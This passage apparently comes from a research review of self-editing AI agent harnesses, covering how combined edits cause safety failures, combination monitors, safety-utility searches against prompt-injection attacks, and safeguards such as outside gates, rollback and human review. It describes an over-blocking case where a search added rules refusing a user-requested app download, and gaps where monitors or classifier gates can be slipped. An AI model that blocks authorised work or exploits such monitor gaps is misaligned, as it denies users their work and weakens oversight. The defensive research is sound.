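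To look for such failures, the researchers took edits produced by published methods for improving an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. They paired these edits and ran each request on four versions of the harness: the original, one with each edit alone, and one with both. A case was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three versions and could still do the task with each edit alone. It counted as a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both edits in place and the trace showed that the combination caused it. The researchers also tested triples in which every single edit and every pair was safe. None of the tests involved an attacker.

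| Benchmark | Pairs that failed | Triples that failed | Pair failures left by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few to test | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues do not present these rates as estimates for deployed systems. The AgentDojo cases use 60 variants of one refund request and only ten different pairs of edits, so a few bad pairs could account for all 22 failures. In Agent Security Bench, the researchers chose the new tools because misusing them would have serious consequences. But the 43 failures from pairs of edits show that approving edits one at a time can produce an unsafe harness.

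Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten versions each of the memory, prompts and tools, there are 1,300 combinations of two or three components. One more version of any component adds 120.

Zhang and colleagues' monitor instead keeps a map of combinations whose parts might interact. After each edit, a small language model adds plausible new combinations to the map. When the agent proposes an action while all the parts of a mapped combination are active, a safety checker examines the action before it takes effect. This stopped 40 of the 43 pair failures. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action stopped 42 failures but added 80 to 140 seconds.

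The checker used each benchmark's own safety criterion. The results therefore show that the monitor usually checks at the right moment, but a deployed checker without that criterion would make more mistakes. The comparison also omits the completion rate without a safeguard, so readers cannot tell how much legitimate work the monitor blocked.

Edits can also combine to make an agent less capable. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a search that gives the agent two attempts at each task and rejects any edit that makes it fail a task it had solved before. Five edits of the same type passed this test, and then a sixth brought a 14% drop in performance. The earlier edits had interacted in ways too small for the test to detect. Allowing two attempts makes small losses hard to see, because a task whose success rate falls from 90% to 60% still passes 84% of the time.

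### Searches that score both safety and utility

Three searches include both safety and task completion in their goals. The table compares the harness each search produced with a baseline. HARDE's baseline is the agent with no defence, while the other two use the harness they started from.

| Search and benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
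| HARDE, AgentDyn | 13.1% → 1.6% | 92.5% → 93.7% | Held out |
| HARDE, Agent-SafetyBench | 30.5% → 12.7% | 86.3% → 84.7% | Held out |
| Evolution Under Fire, AgentDyn (second model) | 32.1% → 0.9% | 60.9% → 63.4% | Same as in the search |
| SHE, Agent-SafetyBench | 8.6% → 5.5% | 33.5% → 47.6% | Held out |

The rows are not comparable because the agents, selected cases and baselines differ. None of the three searches counted stalled runs separately from other unfinished tasks.

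In **HARDE**, Liu and colleagues divide the gate into a trigger, a monitor and a feedback module. The trigger allows some actions, blocks others and sends the rest to the monitor, a language model that judges their risk. The feedback module tells the agent how to continue after a block and can remove planted instructions from what the agent reads. The search first tries a change to each module separately, and the proposer writes a guide based on the results. The search then tries up to ten more edits, each to one module, and keeps the version with the highest Safe Success, which counts only cases where the agent finishes the task and the attack fails. That version scored 93.5% on AgentDyn and 76.4% on Agent-SafetyBench, compared with 81.6% and 62.7% for the agent with no defence.

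A second experiment shows why the score has to include task completion. With the small model Qwen3-8B as monitor, the gate stopped every attack on AgentDyn both before and after the search, but the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 13.6% to 94.7%.

The search used 36 of the 467 AgentDyn cases, and the final test used different ones. But AgentDyn creates its cases by combining 50 usable tasks with 28 attack goals. A random 36 cases would include about half of the tasks and three-quarters of the goals, so many of the held-out cases were new pairings of tasks and goals that had already appeared in the search.

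The closest evidence on stalls comes from SHADE-Arena. Without the feedback module, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 50% to 23%, while the share of attacks stopped fell only from 98% to 92%. In some of the unfinished runs, the agent probably could not recover from a block, but the test had only 14 cases.

In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the proposer rewrite the entire harness program. The proposer can build on a version only if that version keeps at least 80% of the original harness's successes on every utility measure. A second search then writes new attacks against the best harnesses, and the harness search continues with those attacks included.

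The new attacks made the search more effective. The researchers compared further searches with and without them, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Among harnesses at least as useful as the one they finally selected, the lowest attack success rate was 3.0% with the new attacks and 26.1% without them.

The researchers then moved a harness from this search to another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without further edits. Successful attacks fell from 180 to 5 out of 560, and completed tasks rose from 341 to 355, which could be chance. The same 560 cases had guided the search, so the result shows that the harness works with a new model, but not on new tasks. When the second model faced 82 of the newly written attacks, 18% still succeeded, down from 71%. Those attacks were not held out either, so the harness might do worse against an attacker who adapts to it.

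Utility also fell as safety improved on Agent-SafetyBench. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, unsafe responses fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, and helpful ones fell from 54.8% to 48.3%. The 80% floor allows a loss of this size.

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into a system prompt, a set of safety rules, a memory of unresolved failures and a policy for tools. The proposer traces each failure to one or more of these parts and edits only those. The search adopts an edit only if the safety score rises and the utility score does not fall.

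The search used 15 tasks, and the researchers reserved another 185 for the final test. Most of the safety came from the starting harness, which the researchers had designed by hand. It cut the average success rate over five kinds of attack from 34.6% to 8.6%, but it also lowered task completion from 38.7% to 33.5%. The search reduced attack success further, to 5.5%, but its larger contribution was to raise completion to 47.6%. GPT-5.5 both proposed the edits and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases. But the edits also lowered the harm score from 19.8% to 9.8% on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark with a different judge.

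One of the edits shows that a search can adopt a benchmark's definition of a violation. A user asks the agent to "Download the best note-taking app on my phone". The benchmark's safety target is for the agent to recommend apps and leave installation to the user, so the search added rules that block the installation. The user asked for the download, so this is over-blocking by the usual standard of authorisation, but it counts as a safety improvement in the search's scores.

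### Safeguards for automatic edits

Xu recommends keeping safeguards outside the code that the agent can edit. In Xu's system, a fixed interface outside the harness runs every command, which makes it a suitable place for a gate. Wang and colleagues protect their evaluator similarly. The edited harness has no network access or credentials, can only propose tool calls, and cannot alter the tests or the recorded scores.

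A sound gate in this position keeps its guarantee through any edit to the rest of the harness, because soundness covers every possible sequence of proposals. This holds only if all actions still pass through the gate and the information it relies on is also protected. In Bob's case, an outside gate that read the authorised group from the prompt and the accounts from memory would approve the access. A gate that uses a classifier has no such guarantee, because an edit can lead the agent to propose actions that the classifier is worse at judging. An outside gate also doesn't protect liveness, because an edit can still leave the agent in a loop.

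*Code as Agent Harness*, a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), advises developers to treat an edit to the harness like a change to a safety-critical system. The safeguards it lists are safety invariants, held-out regression suites, limited release and rollback. An invariant could be that every tool that moves money goes through the gate. Software can check some invariants by inspecting the code, so finding a rare violation doesn't depend on a test happening to trigger it.

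A regression suite reruns old cases to check that a new version still handles them. It can miss a dangerous combination if no case brings the parts together. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, SHE's method of retesting the whole harness left 12 of the 43 pair failures, while the monitor left 3. A suite should also test for stalls. *SafeEvolve* (2026) rejects edits that worsen safety, ordinary task completion or the quality of execution. Its records of execution quality include loops without progress and invalid tool calls.

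Rollback needs a record of every version. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, a search that always edited its latest version reduced attack success to 28.0%, but attack success was back up to 44.1% in the last version. Their main method can return to any earlier version that meets the utility floor. Undoing only the latest edit may not be enough, since in the HarnessX case the problem had built up over the five edits before the latest one.

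People can also review edits before the search adopts them. *HarnessX* supports human approval for edits above a chosen level of risk, although its experiments did not use it. Reviewing edits is much less work than approving an agent's individual actions. SHE's search ran for 20 rounds and adopted only five versions, so a reviewer would have had time to read each one carefully. But someone who read Bob's two edits separately could reasonably approve both, so the reviewer also needs to see what the whole harness permits after each edit, for example in a list of who can use which account.
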